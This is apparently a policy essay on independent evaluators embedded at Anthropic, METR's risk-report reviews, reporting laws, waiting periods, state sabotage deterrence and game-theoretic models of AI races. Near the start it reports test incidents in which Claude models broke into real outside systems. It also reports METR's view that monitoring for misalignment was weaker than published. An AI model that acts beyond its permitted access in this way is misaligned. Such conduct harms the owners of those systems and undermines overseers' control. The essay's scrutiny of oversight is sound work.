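Six METR employees have desks and computers at Anthropic and see about as much as its own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices.

Preparing transcripts for an outside reviewer led Anthropic to discover an incident it had missed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes tests in which Claude models broke into real outside systems because a testing partner had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents on July 30. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January.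 The company had taken about seven months to notice it, and the public learned of it on September 9. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

Six people can read only a small part of what a company that size produces. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks, to which Anthropic compares itself, have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. He would treat the six as a pilot. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks developers have already retreated from the promise of employee-like access because they have intellectual property to protect.

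Another weak point is that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding. METR takes no payment, but Anthropic still chose it. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that nobody has set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

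### What METR could and could not see

Two METR reviews from the autumn of 2026 show how much depends on access. Both concern Anthropic's August risk report, which assesses the models the company had by July 15. The 186-page report disclosed an unreleased "Model 2", slightly more capable than Mythos 5, according to the forum post *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) covered it on August 14, at most six weeks after Model 2's training ended and 12 weeks before METR's November report.

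| | Review of October 20 | Review of November 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Danger covered | Misaligned behavior in high-stakes settings | AI that automates AI research |
| Evidence | Anthropic's internal version of the report | The internal version and extensive private data |
| Anthropic's control | Could veto or redact; did neither | Could redact private information |
| METR's view of catastrophic risk | Probably low | Low |
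| Time since July 15 | 97 days | 113 days |

For the October review, METR's staff had no data of their own to check. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work "relatively lightweight" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had agreed to it before Anthropic offered employee-like access, so the review did not include that access.

The reviewers still saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the published report, and these made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that their methods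 would detect a higher risk.

That reasoning can't reassure an official for long, because a model's limited ability protects people only until the next model arrives. Anthropic had finished training Model 3, and perhaps Model 4, by the time the review came out.

For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the November review, evaluators had much more access. They again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The reviews covered different dangers, so comparing them cannot show how much of the difference in their findings came from access.

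Neither review was quick. METR took 64 days after the end of its assessment window to publish its first *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and more than three months passed between July 15 and each of these. Embedded evaluators may know about a model during training, but people who rely on their publications wait much longer. The day before Anthropic's October announcement, METR asked developers to allow timely publication.

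### A duty to report

Anthropic proposed a federal reporting law in June 2026. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the law would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious incidents within 15 days. Anthropic also suggested eventually replacing the computing threshold with one based on capabilities.

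Anthropic published its August report about 30 days after the July 15 cutoff. If every company reported twice a year with the same delay, the public would learn of a result one to seven months after testers found it, four months on average. California's officials would gain less than the public because they already get confidential summaries, usually every three months. Monthly reports with the same delay would cut the average wait to six weeks, but staff would spend much more of their time writing them.

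Companies could also technically comply with such a law while revealing little. Mowshowitz cannot think of a way to specify a risk report that would be hard for a determined company to game. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and keeps another as its real policy. He suggests independent auditing, with embedded evaluators as a partial answer to who the auditors should be.

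### Amodei's November plan

On November 30, 2026, Amodei set out a fuller version in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists its main elements:

- a risk assessment before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally;
- independent testing, with government power to block unsafe models;
- embedded evaluators;
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can help develop its successor;
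- safety thresholds that a company must meet before going further.

The early risk assessment could shorten the information lag by helping developers discover capabilities sooner. In the invented example, Alder's staff began using their model on January 11, and testers discovered three weeks later that it could take over water plants. If Alder had needed an assessment before internal use, testers might have found this ability by January 11, but only if they had looked for it. A company under pressure to start using a model might also test it hastily.

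Anthropic already keeps a new model that advances the frontier out of research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and to let a qualified agency extend it. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The wait would give outsiders more time after they hear of a new model, but they would not hear any sooner.

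Under this rule, Alder could not have used its new model to build the next one until March 5 at the earliest, or April 4 with the longer wait. When Alder briefed its government on February 15, officials would have had 18 to 48 days before the model began to speed up research. In the original timeline, the model had already been doing research for five weeks by then. Anthropic finished Model 3 at most three months after Model 2, so a 90-day wait would also have kept Model 2 out of practically all the summer's work on Model 3.

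A company that delays on its own loses ground to its competitors. Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei called this delay "very substantial", because the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Google meanwhile released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18.

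Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at flagging misuse. The pause may make the public safer, but it lengthens the deployment lag. Customers can no longer find out for themselves what the newest models do, so outsiders depend more on what Anthropic and its evaluators publish.

Amodei opposes a full pause, which he considers "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders think slowing down is not enough and have proposed banning AI too powerful for humans to control. Mowshowitz asks whether Amodei would support a pause that included every relevant party, including China.

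### States that watch each other

Rival governments have no evaluators inside each other's companies. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on espionage and sabotage instead. It argues that a state that saw a rival making a bid for AI dominance could sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and in the extreme by bombing data centers. Each side would hold back because it expected the other to find out and respond. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

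The threat of sabotage deters a state only if it expects its rival to find out in time. The watching state needs l + b + r < h, where l is its information lag, b is the time it takes to be convinced, r is the time it takes to organize the sabotage, and h is the time until the rival's AI becomes decisive. Satellite images would show the rival's data centers but not its test results, and public evidence does not establish how much spies would add. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing wouldn't fill the gap, since, as publicly described, it carries news of accidents.

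False alarms would be more dangerous here than in most settings. Bombing a data center could start a war, so a government should want near certainty before doing it. But certainty might come too late, and a government that feared this could strike on weak evidence.

In the tabletop games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran, races often split the players into national blocs, and the losing bloc used military action to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Players also struggled to trust each other under agreements to slow down, and deception was common. These were decisions in a game, but they fit the strategy's premise that a state will not simply accept defeat, and fit less well with the idea that the threat would keep the peace.

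### Transparency and security

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman describe the underlying problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying with an agreement, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. If one side needs more monitoring than the other can safely accept, they cannot make a deal, even when both would prefer one to an arms race. Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in disputes over Iraq's weapons after the Gulf War, in great-power competition between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

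Information that AI companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also matter for judging a model's risks, a person familiar with past talks told Reuters. Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers published, for fear of leaking trade secrets. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds its models' architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but tries to share such details when a risk assessment really needs them. METR has walled off the six evaluators at Anthropic, so even colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see their material.

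Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents this arrangement as a way around the trade-off. Evaluators see details that could help criminals or competitors, and the public gets their evidence and reasoned conclusions. This works only as far as readers trust the evaluators. In METR's November assessment, for instance, Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow down automated research, as Mowshowitz notes. Readers learned that METR saw no major bottleneck but could not check its reasoning.

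Even if the method stays secret, knowing that a result exists can point a rival in the right direction, as Wiener argued about the atomic bomb. A record of a company's unreleased capabilities is also worth stealing, and each evaluator with access to it is another person a spy could bribe or hack. Anthropic limits this risk by having evaluators work on its own computers.

The trade-off is harsher between states, because a rival can use the same facts to plan an attack. An inspector who could confirm that a site was not training a forbidden model would probably learn where its chips, power lines and cooling plant were. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend inspections in which AI systems confirm that a project is keeping to its declared limits without exposing its code. Such a system would have to work on a rival's machines, and both governments would have to trust that nobody had tampered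 with it.

### Rules that favor large companies

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, objects that rules aimed at companies with "armies of lawyers" would let those companies write the rules and shut out everyone else. Compliance does burden smaller firms more. If it cost $10 million a year, that would be 2% of revenue for a company making $500 million and 0.02% for one making $50 billion.

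Anthropic's June proposal partly addresses this, since it would place no duties on startups below its thresholds. But under that exemption, a small company that trained a dangerous model cheaply could legally keep it secret, and officials would have no more notice than they have now.

Whether a waiting period would protect the leading companies depends on which models it covers. Anthropic's 14-day rule applies to models that advance the frontier, and a law with the same scope would delay the leader while followers caught up. If the law covered every large model, the leader would keep its lead.

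Le Pogam also calls the regulator a single point of failure, because Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but did not discuss how to align the officials who could stop it. An agency that can extend a company's wait could do so for political reasons. When the government intervened in June, Anthropic lost the right to serve foreigners within hours. A duty to report would give officials less power over a company than a right to block its models, and it would provide most of the same warning.

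### When knowing more makes a race worse

An evaluator who reports to everyone also tells rivals how close they are to each other. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) and found that this knowledge can increase the risk of an AI disaster. Bova, Müller and Harack restate the model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021).

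Each of n firms has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is c − s. The firm with the highest score wins, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity, e, measures how much a firm dislikes losing. When e is 0, a firm is as happy for a rival to win as to win itself, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

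If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader chooses safety of

s = Δ ÷ e,

up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second firm. With an enmity of 0.5, a leader that is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. A leader that is 0.5 ahead can afford complete safety. Averaged over all possible capabilities, the chance of disaster is 1 − µ ÷ (e(n + 1)) as long as µ is below e.

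The game also has solutions for firms that know less. If no firm knows even its own capability, each chooses s = µ ÷ (ne). If each knows only its own, it chooses s = c ÷ (1 + e(n − 1)). Safety is again at most 1. The table compares the chance of disaster when there are two firms.

| µ | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each firm knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
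| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in every row of the table, because a firm that does not know whether it is ahead or behind has less reason to gamble. But developers test their own models, so they cannot remain ignorant. A disclosure rule would move them from the second-to-last column, where each firm knows only its own capability, to the last, where each also knows its rivals'. When µ is low, cutting corners does more than skill to decide who wins. Firms that cannot see each other then take large risks in case the race is close, and disclosure helps by letting a clear leader relax. When µ is high, capable firms are already fairly careful, and disclosure mainly reveals close races, where firms have more reason to cut corners because a small shortcut would win.

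*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) is more favorable to openness. According to the summary in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), it finds that publicly revealing capabilities lowers the risk unless the race is highly rivalrous and cutting corners on safety practically guarantees a win. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model assumes the second of these conditions, since the higher score always wins. In real competition, a company that skips safety tests to release a month early improves its chances but can still lose to a better product, so the case for openness is more plausible for companies. Two states that each believed the first superintelligence would decide everything would be closer to the exception.

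Reducing enmity would make disclosure safer. Bova and colleagues study a Windfall Clause, under which firms promise to donate a share of any enormous profits from AI. If firms pledged half the prize to causes whose success they disliked 40% as much as a disaster, their effective enmity would fall from 0.5 to about 0.31. A leader 0.1 ahead would then choose a safety level of 0.32, up from 0.2. Firms in the model rarely want to withdraw after learning each other's capabilities, so they could sign first and disclose afterward.

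### A race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave when they can see a rival's progress. They analyzed the choices of 338 people recruited online and matched in pairs. Each person played a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps.

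| Your choice | Your payoff if the rival plays Safe | Your payoff if the rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of ending it, so the average was nine. The player who had moved further won a prize of 100, which players split if they tied. The winner, or both players after a tie, then risked a setback that would wipe out their earnings. That risk was the group's maximum (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe.

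The prize gave players a strong incentive to choose Unsafe occasionally. Over nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 each. If one of them chose Unsafe once, that player would win outright and expect to earn about 99, even with the maximum risk at 90%.

Neither of Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered hypotheses was supported. Players with a maximum risk of 60% chose Unsafe about as often as those with 90%, and players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. The clearest pattern in the exploratory analysis was imitation. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high when the rival had chosen it in the previous round (p = 0.002).

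The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind was associated with about a third higher odds of choosing Unsafe. This was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). When the player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, being ahead instead went with slightly more Unsafe play. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these associations come from an exploratory analysis and don't prove cause. The game was also short, and a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone.

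The imitation result gives some support to both sides of the argument about disclosure. If companies behave like these players, news that a rival has cut corners will lead others to do the same, while news that it has been careful may encourage care. But every player saw the rival's last move, position and accumulated risk, so the experiment could not show what people would do if they knew less or found out later. Hiding the rival's progress from half of the pairs, or revealing it three rounds late, would test that.
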